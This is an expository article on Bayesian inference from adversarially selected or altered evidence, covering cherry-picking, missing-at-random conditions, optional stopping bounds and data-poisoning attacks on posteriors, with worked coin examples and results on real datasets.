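# Bayesian updating on evidence chosen by an adversary

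## What changes when an adversary chooses the evidence

Bayesian updating means revising probabilities by Bayes' rule when data come in. A reasoner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, observes some data, and ends with a posterior probability, which is higher than the prior for the hypotheses that made those data likely. The calculation ordinarily treats the data as if nobody had chosen them.

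Evidence often comes from an adversary, meaning an agent who decides which data the reasoner sees, or alters some of them, to move the reasoner's beliefs. For example, a company that wants a drug or a merger approved holds far more data than the regulator does and decides which of them to submit. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, points out that a regulator can more easily verify that submitted data are real than that they are complete. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, call the assumption that data arise benignly "foundational but fragile". When that assumption fails, the harm depends on what the adversary can do and what the reasoner knows about the adversary.

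### Odds, bits and KL divergence

The effect of an adversary is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2/3 means odds of 2, and a probability of 1/10 means odds of 1/9. In this form Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good uses the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to give a six one time in three. A six has probability 1/3 if the die is loaded and 1/6 if it is fair, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Starting odds of 1/9 that the die is loaded become 2/9 after one six and 8/9 after three.

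Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio gives the evidence in bits, and one bit doubles the odds. Each six adds 1 bit in favor of the loaded die. Any other face has a likelihood ratio of 4/5, which subtracts about 0.32 bits. Alan Turing used this method, in base 10, to break ciphers in 1941. Good (1979) recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* that Turing named his unit the ban, after the town of Banbury, where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed.

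We can add up evidence piece by piece only if the pieces are independent of one another given the hypothesis, as throws of a die are. An adversary who sees all the throws before choosing which to report breaks this condition, because the choice to report a throw depends on the results of all of them.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of an outcome's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under another, averaged over outcomes using the first distribution's probabilities. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability 1/3, and that the rival hypothesis puts the probability at 2/3. Each tail gives one bit of evidence for the truth, and each head gives one bit against it, so the divergence is 2/3 - 1/3 = 1/3 of a bit per toss. KL divergence is never negative, which means that untouched data push the reasoner towards the truth on average. Good credits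 Turing with seeing what this inequality meant for inference, although physicists already knew the algebra.

### The coin example

*Deception by cherry picking*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3, though the reasoner knows only that the probability is either 1/3 or 2/3. Someone tosses the coin 2,000 times, picks out 100 tosses of which 70 are heads, and hopes that the reasoner will take them for a random sample.

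In this worked example, the prior odds are even. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the 2/3 coin, so it counts as +1 bit, and each tail counts as -1 bit. Seventy heads and thirty tails add up to +40 bits, which gives the reasoner odds of about a trillion to one in favour of the wrong hypothesis. The reasoner gets these odds by face-value updating, which means applying Bayes' rule to the shown data (the data that reach the reasoner) as if nobody had selected or altered them.

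In the full 2,000 tosses, a coin of this kind gives about 667 heads and 1,333 tails, or -666 bits, which agrees with the divergence of 1/3 of a bit per toss. The odds against the 2/3 coin are then a 201-digit number to one. Showing only one toss in twenty reversed this conclusion, even though every toss shown was real.

Suppose the reasoner knows that the adversary would have shown 70 heads and 30 tails whichever coin it was. The adversary could almost certainly do this with either coin, because the 1/3 coin yields about 667 heads, give or take a few dozen, and the 2/3 coin yields about as many tails. The chance of being shown such a sample is therefore practically 1 under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is also practically 1 and the evidence is worth about zero bits. The reasoner should stay at even odds. The same hundred tosses would be worth 40 bits if they were a fair sample.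 The difference lies in the selection rule, the rule (possibly random) by which the adversary turns the full data into the shown data.

### Measuring the harm

The usual measure of the damage an adversary has done is the distance between the reasoner's posterior and the clean posterior, which the reasoner would have reached from the full, unaltered data. This measure excludes errors due to chance, which distance from the truth would include. For example, ten honest tosses of the 1/3 coin show more heads than tails about one time in thirteen, and a reasoner who sees them all will then lean the wrong way even without an adversary.

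KL divergence is a common measure of the distance. In the worked example, the clean posterior is all but certain of the 1/3 coin, while the face-value posterior gives that coin a probability of about 2 to the power -40. The divergence from the clean posterior to the face-value one is about 40 bits. In the other direction it is about 666 bits, since KL divergence is not symmetric, and a bound stated for one direction need not hold for the other. Statisticians who study outliers generally put the clean posterior first, and they call the divergence, as a function of how far someone has moved an observation, the posterior influence function. *Robust and Conjugate Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Processes* (2025) defines a posterior as robust if this function stays bounded however far the observation moves, which is a typical definition.

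Distance from the clean posterior has a weakness as a measure, because beliefs usually matter for the decisions they inform. Naveiro and colleagues study an attacker who wants only to change which action the reasoner takes, and find that deleting a handful of observations can be enough. A small shift in the posterior can flip the choice when two actions are nearly tied, while a large shift may not change it when one action is far ahead. The distance still has the advantage that it can be computed without knowing the reasoner's aims.

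### Five powers an adversary may have

"Adversary" covers agents with very different means, and a rule that is safe against some of them is useless against others.

The mildest power an adversary can have is deciding when to stop. The adversary tosses the coin in front of the reasoner and stops when the count of heads looks good. The reasoner sees every toss, so the face-value posterior equals the clean one. A commenter on the cherry-picking post suspected that a stopping rule might still have the same effect as dishonest selection, and connected this to an old dispute in statistics over the likelihood principle, which holds that only the probability of the data actually observed should count. The two manipulations differ in that an adversary who can only choose when to stop can't leave out unwelcome tosses.

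In Gao's model, a sender holds a large set of real observations and may submit any subset of them, so the sender can imitate the data that a more favourable state of the world would have produced. Suppose the coin was tossed 2,000 times and landed heads 667 times. The adversary could submit all 667 heads and only 333 of the tails, which would look exactly like 1,000 honest tosses of the 2/3 coin and, at face value, provide 334 bits of evidence for it. Gao notes that hiding data makes the set smaller, and the reasoner can see its size. However, the reasoner could tell that 1,000 tosses were missing only if they knew there had been 2,000.

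An adversary may also repeat data. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) models both hiding and repeating by giving every true observation a whole-number weight: 0 if the adversary deletes it, 1 if they leave it alone, and k if they show it k times. Face-value updating then multiplies each observation's log-likelihood by its weight. A head worth 1 bit counts for 40 bits if the adversary presents it as forty separate tosses. Carreau and colleagues limit the total number of deletions and extra copies, as well as the copies of any one observation, because they reason that heavier tampering is easier to detect. The attack targets what they call an oblivious Bayesian, who has not considered that an adversary might exist.

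Replacing data is even more powerful than hiding it, because the adversary is no longer limited to true observations. Hiding a tail moves the total by one bit, while turning a tail into a head moves it by two. To bring the full 2,000 tosses from -666 bits to +40, an adversary would have to delete 706 tails but alter only 353. The standard model limits this power by a contamination fraction, the share of observations that come from the adversary instead of the true source. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) uses this model as a mixture in which a fraction ε of the data sits at an arbitrarily chosen point. Each coin toss counts for at most one bit, but measurements on an open-ended scale have no such limit. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) proves that one altered measurement can have unbounded influence on the textbook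 update with linear relations and Gaussian noise.

The remaining power is the adversary's knowledge. Naveiro and colleagues assume an attacker who has seen the data and knows the reasoner's prior and likelihood, which is a natural benchmark for an informed opponent. This attacker may still not know which hypothesis is true. An attacker who does know can make the selection rule depend on the true hypothesis, which can reverse which hypothesis the shown data support.

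Suppose the coin is tossed twice. The adversary sees both tosses and must truthfully report the face of one without saying which. If the tosses agree, the adversary has only one face to report. If they differ, which happens with probability 4/9 for either coin, the adversary can report a head or a tail.

| What the adversary does when the tosses differ | Chance of reporting a head, 2/3 coin | Chance of reporting a head, 1/3 coin | Likelihood ratio of a reported head |
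|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the tosses; always reports a head | 8/9 | 5/9 | 1.6 |
| Knows the coin; reports a head only for the 1/3 coin | 4/9 | 5/9 | 0.8 |

If the adversary knows only the tosses, no reporting rule can push the likelihood ratio below 1.6, so a reported head is still worth at least 0.68 bits of evidence for the 2/3 coin. An adversary who also knows which coin was tossed can make the same report evidence against the 2/3 coin. This distinction hardly matters in the 2,000-toss example, because anyone who has seen that many tosses practically knows the coin. The same is true in Gao's model, where a sender with any appreciable amount of data has learned the true state from them. The distinction matters more when the full data are few or noisy.

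### The question and five answers

The cherry-picking post ends with a request for "the theory of how to update on evidence provided by adversaries", if there is one. In reply, readers pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* on Read the Sequences, which uses the same kind of coin and a "clever arguer" who makes only true statements but chooses which ones. One reader doubted that the essay settled the issue. There is still no single theory, but different fields have developed at least five approaches for different adversaries.

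- Take the data at face value. Against an adversary who can only decide when to stop, ordinary updating keeps guarantees that no amount of patience on the adversary's part can break.
- Model the adversary. The reasoner treats the report as the outcome of somebody's choice and applies Bayes' rule to the fact that this person, with these motives, chose to show these data.
- Limit the adversary's power. If at most a known share of the data is false, or if the adversary could have chosen among only so many reports, then the distance from the clean posterior may have a computable bound; the LessWrong poster's own suggestion, a discount based on the description length of the shown data, is a relative of this idea.
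- Allow for a range of adversaries. A reasoner who cannot settle on one selection rule computes a posterior for each rule that seems possible, and then either reports the whole range or acts on the worst case.
- Change the update rule. The reasoner gives up the exact form of Bayes' rule so that no single observation can pull too hard, as in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026), where the influence of an observation stays bounded however extreme it becomes.

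Each answer leads to errors when there is no adversary or the adversary is of a different kind than assumed. A reasoner who discounts 40 bits of evidence that no adversary selected to zero, for example, ignores odds of about a trillion to one. The choice between answers therefore depends on two empirical questions: whether anyone can model an adversary well enough to rely on the model, and how strongly the evidence people meet in practice has been selected.

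## What face-value updating guarantees

Face-value updating, the simplest of the five answers, gives exactly the right posterior against some adversaries and still guarantees something against the rest.

### When the selection rule cancels

Let x stand for the shown data and z for the hidden data. Let s(x, z) be the probability that the selection rule shows x and hides z when the full data are x and z together. A reasoner who takes the selection rule into account computes, for each hypothesis h,

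posterior of h ∝ prior of h × Σ P(x, z | h) × s(x, z)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the sum runs over every value the hidden data could have. Suppose that s has the same value whatever the hidden data are. It then comes out of the sum, and what remains inside adds up to P(x | h), the probability of the shown data. Every hypothesis now carries the same factor s, so s disappears when the reasoner rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The result is face-value updating.

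Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave this condition for surveys and experiments with missing data and called it "missing at random". The name is misleading, because the selection can depend heavily on the data the reasoner sees, as long as it doesn't depend on the rest.

In this example, someone tosses the coin from the last section twice. The reasoner sees that the first toss was a head and that the second is hidden. Two selection rules could have produced this report.

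| Selection rule | Chance of this report, 2/3 coin | Chance of this report, 1/3 coin | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the first toss; show the second only if the first was a tail | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Show every head and hide every tail | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | 1 |

Under the first rule, the second toss stays hidden however it landed, so the selection doesn't affect the update and the head provides its face value of one bit of evidence. Under the second rule, the gap reveals that the second toss was a tail, which cancels the one bit from the head.

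Rubin also requires the parameter of the selection process to be "distinct" from the one the reasoner wants to learn. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) show in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that, for a Bayesian, it is enough for the two to be independent in the prior. An adversary who knows which coin it is can violate this condition. Suppose the adversary shows only the first toss if it is the 2/3 coin and both tosses if it is the 1/3 coin. The result of the second toss doesn't affect whether the reasoner sees it, but the number of tosses shown identifies the coin.

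Seaman and colleagues also found that statisticians use "missing at random" in two senses. In Rubin's sense, the condition concerns only the report that the reasoner actually received. Many later writers require it of every report that the reasoner might have received. Bayesian updating needs only Rubin's weaker condition, so a reasoner who knows that nothing is missing can take the report at face value, even if the adversary would have hidden other results. Suppose the adversary follows the rule that hides tails, but both tosses land heads and the adversary shows both. This report has probability 4/9 with one coin and 1/9 with the other, so it provides the full two bits of evidence, as long as the reasoner knows that there were only two tosses.

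Both versions of the condition apply to the selection rule in the reasoner's model, so a reasoner who is wrong about the adversary can satisfy the condition and still get a bad posterior.

When the selection cancels, face-value updating gives the correct posterior for someone who has only the shown data. This can differ from the clean posterior, because the hidden data may hold information that the reasoner lacks. But it equals the average of the clean posteriors that the reasoner considers possible, so the reasoner has no reason to expect the hidden data to move the posterior in one direction rather than the other.

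### Coarsening at random

Some reports give partial information about an observation instead of omitting it entirely. For example, a doctor may know only that a patient survived for more than five years. In 1991 Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin extended the condition to such reports under the name coarsening at random. It requires every state compatible with a report to have been equally likely to lead to that report.

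*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone throws a die and truthfully reports either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6", choosing between the two reports at random when the die lands on 3 or 4. Suppose the die is fair and the report is "1 to 4". Face-value updating makes the four numbers equally likely, which gives 3 or 4 a probability of 1/2. But the correct probability is 1/3, because a 1 or a 2 always leads to this report, while a 3 or a 4 leads to it only half the time.

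Changing how the reporter chooses can't fix this. Since a 1 always leads to "1 to 4", coarsening at random requires that a 3 always lead to it too. But a 6 always leads to "3 to 6", so a 3 must also always lead to that report, and it can't always lead to both.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only if the sets of states that lead to different reports don't overlap, so that the true state determines which report the reasoner gets. When two reports overlap and each can occur, the condition fails except in degenerate cases. They trace several well-known puzzles, including the Monty Hall problem, to this failure, and conclude that the condition holds "rather infrequently".

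Coarsening at random does hold in one case that matters for adversaries, when someone picks a measuring instrument without any knowledge of the true state and then truthfully reports its reading. Grünwald and Halpern show this, and they say such cases are common in work on missing data and survival times, which explains why statisticians rely on the condition so much. An adversary who must choose the question before learning anything about the answer therefore can't mislead a face-value reasoner, whatever the motive, but adversaries usually learn something about the answer before they choose.

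### An adversary who can only decide when to stop

If an adversary tosses the coin in the open and can only decide when to stop, the clean posterior does not change. The decision to stop after the tenth toss, for example, depends only on the first ten tosses, all of which the reasoner has seen, so the selection factor is the same under every hypothesis and cancels.

The likelihood principle implies that a Bayesian ends up with the same posterior whether the experimenter fixed the number of observations in advance or stopped because the results looked good. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) traces this point to Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage. Many statisticians find it hard to accept, because a patient experimenter can make the most common classical test reject a true hypothesis. That test uses a p-value, the probability of getting data at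 least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true, and someone who keeps sampling will eventually get a p-value as small as they like.

If a hypothesis is false, the likelihood ratio favouring it over the true one has probability at most 1/k of ever reaching k, however long an adversary keeps gathering evidence.

To prove this, let T be the true hypothesis and F the false one, and list every sequence of observations that ends when the likelihood ratio for F over T first reaches k. Each sequence on the list is at least k times as probable under F as under T. No sequence on the list can be the beginning of another, so at most one of them can happen, and their probabilities under F add up to at most 1. Their probabilities under T therefore add up to at most 1/k. That sum is the probability that the ratio ever reaches k when T is true.

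Jean Ville proved a more general form, now called Ville's inequality, in his 1939 thesis. As Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009) explain in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, Ville thought of the ratio as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, can't go into debt, and bets against T at the odds T implies. If T is true, these bets are fair. With the 1/3 coin, the next toss doubles the ratio with probability 1/3 and halves it with probability 2/3, so on average the ratio stays the same. In everyday terms, the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most one half (*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, 2025).

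D. Kerridge published a version of the inequality for posteriors in 1963, and Herbert Robbins applied the inequality to statistical testing in 1970. Fowlie (2021) reworks Kerridge's proof for unequal priors in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*. The probability that sampling stops with the posterior of the true hypothesis below p is at most p/(1 - p), multiplied by the prior odds against the truth. At even prior odds, an adversary who wants to push the posterior of the truth below one in a thousand has at most a 1 in 999 chance of succeeding. Fowlie notes that in the other cases the adversary could sample forever.

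For the coin, the bound is exact whenever k is a power of two. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) splits the gap between 1/k and the true probability into three parts. The first comes from the ratio jumping past k instead of landing on it, the second from any tendency of the ratio to fall on average, and the third from sequences where the ratio never reaches k but keeps some of its value. The coin has none of these, because the evidence moves one bit at a time, the bets are fair, and a ratio that never reaches k shrinks to zero.

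The adversary of the last section, who could hide tosses, was almost certain to get 40 bits of evidence for the wrong coin. An adversary who can only choose when to stop tossing does so with probability 2 to the power -40, or about one in a trillion.

An adversary who needs only one bit has a 1/3 chance of getting it from one toss, an 11/27 chance within three tosses, and a 1/2 chance with no limit on tosses. Deciding when to stop therefore helps the adversary, but the reasoner's odds remain correct, even if the reasoner knows the adversary's plan. Suppose the adversary plans to stop as soon as the evidence for the 2/3 coin reaches m bits. This is certain to happen eventually with the 2/3 coin, and happens with probability 2 to the power -m with the 1/3 coin. The fact that the adversary stopped therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 to the power m, which is m bits, the same as the tosses at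 face value.

The guarantee assumes that T and F assign the correct probabilities to what happens next throughout the experiment. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns against reading Ville's inequality as permission to change the later part of an experiment once the earlier part is complete. If the adversary swaps the coin halfway through and the reasoner doesn't notice, the proof no longer applies.

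### A bound that holds on average over the prior

In the coin example, T is a single distribution. Often it is a family of distributions, such as "the drug has some effect", with a prior over the possible sizes of the effect. The proof still works if we use the family's average, weighted by the prior, as the probability of the data under T. But the 1/k bound then holds only for that average, and the chance of being misled can be much higher for particular members of the family.

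Suppose mint A makes coins that land heads with probability 1/3, except for one in a hundred that lands heads with probability 2/3. All of mint B's coins land heads with probability 2/3. The reasoner wants to know which mint a coin came from, and it is in fact one of mint A's rare ones. Seven more heads than tails are enough to bring the likelihood ratio for mint B above 50. This coin is certain to reach that lead eventually, so the adversary only has to wait. Across all of mint A's coins, however, the chance of reaching a ratio of 50 is about 1.8%, which is within the 2% bound.

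A reasoner whose prior correctly describes how often such coins turn up should expect to be misled by one coin in a hundred, and has no grounds for objecting when it happens. De Heide and Grünwald argue that few Bayesians have such a prior, because they usually take theirs from a textbook or a software package.

Their experiments start from a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. Rouder generated data under two hypotheses, that a mean is zero and that it is drawn from a bell-shaped prior, and stopped each run when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the run had 25 observations. The final odds matched how often each hypothesis was true. Among runs that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1, for example, the favoured hypothesis was true about 3.5 times as often as the other. Rouder concluded that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians.

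De Heide and Grünwald repeated the exercise with a standard Bayesian t-test, using an invented example in which a new fertiliser might change the average height of wheat from one metre. When they drew the size of the effect from the test's own prior, the odds were again accurate. They then fixed the new average at 1.3 metres, which is quite plausible under the prior. The odds were slightly off with 10 observations per run and much further off with optional stopping, where the odds in runs that stopped early were considerably higher than the data justified.

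How much this matters depends on whether anyone believes the prior. The prior in this test has such heavy tails that it would give more than a one in twenty chance that a fertiliser adds six metres to a crop that normally grows to two. De Heide and Grünwald also asked several Bayesians who use another standard prior, for the bias of a coin, whether they would take a bet that is favourable under that prior, and most declined. Some default priors depend on the number of observations, so with optional stopping it isn't clear which prior the reasoner should have started with.

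The 1/k bound still holds for some families. De Heide and Grünwald say it covers the t-test when the hypothesis of no effect is true, because the only unknown under that hypothesis is the noise level, and the test's prior on the noise level has a special symmetry. They conjecture that such cases are the only exceptions.

An adversary can make the weakness worse by choosing what to run the experiment on. Someone who has a bag of mint A's coins and knows which are rare can pick a rare one, then toss it honestly and openly as many times as needed to mislead the observer.

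### Predicting the next observation

The guarantees so far depend on how the data were generated. Bayesian updating also has a guarantee that holds for every sequence of observations, including one chosen entirely by an adversary.

Suppose the reasoner has to state a probability for each observation before seeing it, and then pays a penalty equal to the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability given to what happened. This penalty is called log loss. An outcome that the reasoner gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one given 1/4 costs two bits. The Bayesian forecast is a mixture, the average of the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current posteriors. For every hypothesis h and every sequence,

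total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of h + log₂(1 / prior of h)

To prove this, multiply together the probabilities that the mixture gave to each observation in turn. By the rules of conditional probability, the product is the probability that the mixture gave to the whole sequence at the start:

P(sequence) = Σ prior of h × P(sequence | h)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. Taking the negative logarithm of each side turns the products into total losses and gives the bound. The proof does not assume that the data are random or that any hypothesis is true.

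With two coins and even prior odds, the excess is at most log₂ 2, or one bit, over a sequence of any length. With a thousand equally likely hypotheses, it is at most about ten bits. This limit is often called a regret bound because it compares the forecaster with the hypothesis that did best in hindsight.

The bound allows bad forecasts. An adversary who sees each forecast can always show the face that the reasoner considers less likely, so the reasoner's log loss is at least one bit per toss. The resulting sequence has about as many heads as tails, so both coins also predict it badly, and the reasoner does no worse than they do.

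Suppose the adversary shows, one by one, the 100 tosses with 70 heads that it picked from 2,000 tosses of a 1/3 coin. The 2/3 hypothesis has a total loss of about 88.5 bits, and the true 1/3 hypothesis has a loss of about 128.5 bits. The face-value reasoner's loss is about 89.5 bits, one bit more than that of the 2/3 hypothesis. The reasoner becomes almost certain of the wrong coin but still predicts the shown tosses well, because 2/3 is close to the share of heads among the tosses this adversary shows.

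The other 1,900 tosses contain about 597 heads, or 31%. A reasoner who must bet on each of them without learning how any of the others landed will put the chance of heads at 2/3 every time. The reasoner's total loss will be about 706 bits higher than that of the true hypothesis. The regret bound does not rule this out, because it covers only observations that the reasoner goes on to see and learn from.

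Whether the prediction guarantee is useful therefore depends on what the reasoner wants to predict. Face-value updating on a drug company's published trials predicts the company's next published trial about as well as the best hypothesis under consideration. But a doctor wants to predict what the drug will do for the next patient, and the guarantee doesn't cover that because the company doesn't select the patient's outcome.

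### Why a filter differs from a stopping rule

A commenter on the cherry-picking post likened stopping rules to dishonest selection, and the worry is reasonable. If an experimenter's intentions don't matter when they stop early, why should they matter when they leave something out?

The same calculation applies whether the adversary chooses when to stop tossing or which tosses to report. A reasoner should use the probability of everything they have observed, including the fact that they received this particular report. If the adversary chooses when to stop, this is the probability of the tosses multiplied by a factor that depends only on tosses the reasoner has seen, so the factor cancels in Bayes' rule. But if the adversary filters the tosses, the factor depends on tosses the reasoner hasn't seen and doesn't cancel. The likelihood principle holds in both cases, as long as the data include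 the report itself.

Choosing when to stop tossing also differs from choosing how much of the record to show. If the adversary stops tossing after the first head and the reasoner sees a single head, that head provides one bit of evidence for the 2/3 coin. Suppose instead that the adversary tosses the coin twice in private and shows the record only up to the point where it most favors the 2/3 coin. The reasoner then sees a single head exactly when the tosses were a head and then a tail, which has probability 2/9 with either coin, so the same observation provides no evidence about which coin was tossed.

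Shafer and colleagues study this kind of exaggeration, in which someone reports the highest value the evidence has reached instead of its current value. The 1/k bound still limits how often the peak reaches k, because it covers the ratio at every moment. But a peak of k no longer justifies odds of k to one. They show that a reasoner who knows the figure is a peak can shrink it by a fixed formula to recover a valid measure of evidence.

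The protection weakens further if the adversary can throw away whole runs. Suppose the adversary tosses the 1/3 coin in eight long, separate runs, stopping each run if the evidence for the 2/3 coin reaches three bits. About one run in eight reaches that threshold. If the reasoner sees all eight runs, they can add up the evidence, and the 1/k bound applies to the total. But if the adversary only has to show one run that reached the threshold, they will be able to do so about two times in three.

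## How far face-value updating can be misled

An adversary who can only decide when to stop has at most a 1/k chance of reaching odds of k for a false hypothesis. An adversary who can hide data faces no such bound and, with enough data to choose from, can push a face-value reasoner to any odds.

### Any odds, given enough data

Let T again be the true hypothesis and F the false one. Suppose an observation x is r times as likely under F as under T, where r > 1, and has probability q > 0 under T. The adversary collects independent observations, shows every x and hides everything else.

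A face-value reasoner multiplies the odds of F by r for each x, so m copies of x multiply the odds by r to the power m. Unless the reasoner's prior rules F out entirely, the odds pass any figure k once m is large enough, and the adversary only has to find that many copies. Among n observations, about qn will be x, and the chance of finding fewer than m shrinks to zero as n grows. By collecting enough observations, the adversary can therefore reach odds of k with a probability as close to 1 as they like.

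The condition on x is easy to meet. Probabilities add up to 1 under each hypothesis, so if F and T differ, F must give some outcome a higher probability than T does. The condition fails only if T makes every such outcome impossible. Suppose the true coin has two tails and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair. Every toss lands tails, which supports the truth, so the adversary does best by showing nothing.

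In the worked example of the 1/3 coin, the adversary shows only the heads, r is 2 and q is 1/3. Each head adds one bit of evidence for the 2/3 coin, so 40 bits take 40 heads, or about 120 tosses, give or take 15. Every three further tosses double the odds for the 2/3 coin, on average. If the 120 tosses contain 40 heads and 80 tails, the full data give odds of about a trillion to one for the 1/3 coin, while the heads alone, taken at face value, give the same odds for the 2/3 coin.

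A run of 40 heads should look suspicious, since even the 2/3 coin produces one only about once in eleven million attempts. Face-value updating ignores this because it compares only the hypotheses under consideration, and the run is even rarer with the 1/3 coin. The adversary can also make the data look ordinary by showing one tail for every two heads. Reaching forty bits then requires 80 heads and 40 tails, and the adversary needs about 240 tosses to find 80 heads, only twice as many as for the run of 40.

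The size of the full data limits the adversary. If 120 tosses include 40 heads, the adversary can produce at most 40 bits of evidence for the 2/3 coin by hiding tosses. A later section derives bounds from limits of this kind.

### One altered observation

With the 1/3 and 2/3 coins, no toss is worth more than one bit, but a measurement on an open-ended scale has no such ceiling, so altering a single one can be enough. Suppose that a measurement follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and that its mean is either 0 or 1. The likelihood ratio of a measurement x in favour of the mean of 1 is

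exp(-(x - 1)²/2) / exp(-x²/2) = exp(x - 1/2)

which is about 1.44 × (x - 1/2) bits. This grows without limit as x grows.

If the mean is 0, a hundred unaltered measurements typically provide about 72 bits of evidence for that value. An adversary who replaces one of them with 78 turns this into about 40 bits for the wrong mean. A reasoner who looks at the data would notice the 78, because the other values rarely fall outside -3 to 3. If the adversary only uses values up to 3, each replacement shifts the total by about 4.3 bits, so the same result takes about 26 replacements. A single altered value is therefore most dangerous when nobody inspects the data or when extreme values are normal for that kind of data.

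The same thing happens when the mean could be any number. Suppose the reasoner's prior for the mean is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and there are 99 measurements. The posterior mean is then the sum of the measurements divided by 100, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.1. If the adversary adds Δ to one measurement, the posterior mean moves by Δ/100, but the standard deviation, and so the reasoner's confidence, stays the same. Adding 100 moves the posterior mean by 1, which is ten posterior standard deviations.

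For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance. Here it is about Δ²/139 bits, or 72 bits when Δ is 100. More honest data would reduce the effect of the altered measurement, but the adversary can always offset this by choosing a larger value, unless the reasoner's update rule limits the influence of each observation.

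### The weighted posterior

Hiding and repeating both amount to giving each true observation a weight: 0 if the adversary deletes it, 1 if they keep it, and more if they repeat it. If the observations X₁, X₂, and so on have weights w₁, w₂, and so on, the weighted posterior is

posterior of h ∝ prior of h × P(X₁ | h)^w₁ × P(X₂ | h)^w₂ × …

Carreau and colleagues study an adversary who has a target posterior in mind and looks for the weights that bring the reasoner's posterior as close to it as possible. They measure closeness by the KL divergence from the target to the weighted posterior, which works out as

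divergence = constant - (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …) + log Z(w)

Here A₁ is the average of log P(X₁ | h) over the target posterior, and the averages for the other observations are defined the same way. Z(w) is the normalizing constant of the weighted posterior.

This divergence is convex in the weights, meaning it never curves downwards. The part with the A's is linear in the weights, so only log Z(w) can curve. The slope of log Z(w) in w₁ is the average of log P(X₁ | h) under the weighted posterior. Its curvature in any direction is the variance, under the same posterior, of a combination of the log-likelihoods, and a variance can't be negative.

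Because the divergence is convex in the weights, if no small change in the weights improves the attack, no large change will either. The adversary can therefore find the best fractional weights by repeatedly taking small steps that reduce the divergence. Each step raises the weight of observations that are more likely, on average, under the target beliefs than under the reasoner's current ones, and lowers the weight of those that are less likely.

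Suppose the reasoner starts with even odds between the two coins, and the adversary wants them to be certain of the 2/3 coin. If the weighted tosses add up to S bits of evidence for that coin, the divergence is log₂(1 + 2^-S). It is 1.58 bits when S is -1, 1 bit when S is 0 and 0.58 bits when S is 1. Each extra bit of evidence brings the reasoner closer to the target, but by less than the one before.

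An attacker can't delete half a record, so a real attack needs whole-number weights, and the best ones are hard to find. But no whole-number attack can get closer to the target than the fractional solution with the same number of changes. Anyone who holds the full data can use this limit to check how exposed a conclusion is to such an attack.

To keep the problem convex, the adversary must specify the whole target posterior, including beliefs they don't care about. Naveiro and colleagues let the adversary specify only a few posterior averages, or only the decision they want. The adversary then chooses weights to minimise the squared distance between those averages and their desired values, which is generally not a convex problem. A search can get stuck before it finds the best attack, so the damage in the paper's experiments is a lower bound on what a well-informed adversary could do.

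### Attacks on real data

Both groups tested their attacks on existing data sets. Carreau and colleagues let the adversary delete data and add extra copies. In the two cases below from Naveiro and colleagues, the adversary could only delete data.

| Data | Changes | Quantity | Clean posterior | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit trial in Mexico | 20 among 16,560 records (0.12%) | Effect on business profit | Mean -4.71 | Mean 6.28, interval 0.02 to 12.43 |
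| House prices in Boston | 30 among 404 records (7%) | Effect of the number of rooms on price | Mean 3.2 | Mean 0.8 |
| Soil along the river Meuse | 20 of 152 samples (13%) | Effect of frequent flooding on zinc | Mean 0.42, interval 0.18 to 0.66 | Mean 0.05, interval -0.21 to 0.30 |
| Radon in Minnesota homes | 7 of 919 homes (0.8%) | Expected health cost minus cost of remediation | 188 | -24 |

The intervals hold 95% of the posterior probability.

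The microcredit trial randomly assigned businesses to be offered small loans or to a control group. In the clean posterior, the effect on profit has a standard deviation of about 6, so zero is well within the plausible range and a policymaker would see no reliable benefit. After 20 changes, the plausible range lies just above zero, and the same policymaker might expand the programme. The attack also makes the reasoner more confident, cutting the standard deviation to 3.2. One business that was offered loans had an extreme result, and deleting it raises the estimated effect and lowers the estimated noise.

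With the Boston data, the adversary wanted the reasoner to believe that the number of rooms has no effect on a house's price, and to leave the reasoner's other beliefs alone. The adversary deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few, and copied a house with many rooms and a middling price. The estimated effect of a house's age hardly moved, so a reasoner who checked that estimate for signs of tampering would have found nothing wrong. When the adversary could change 12% of the records, the posterior for the effect of rooms was concentrated near zero.

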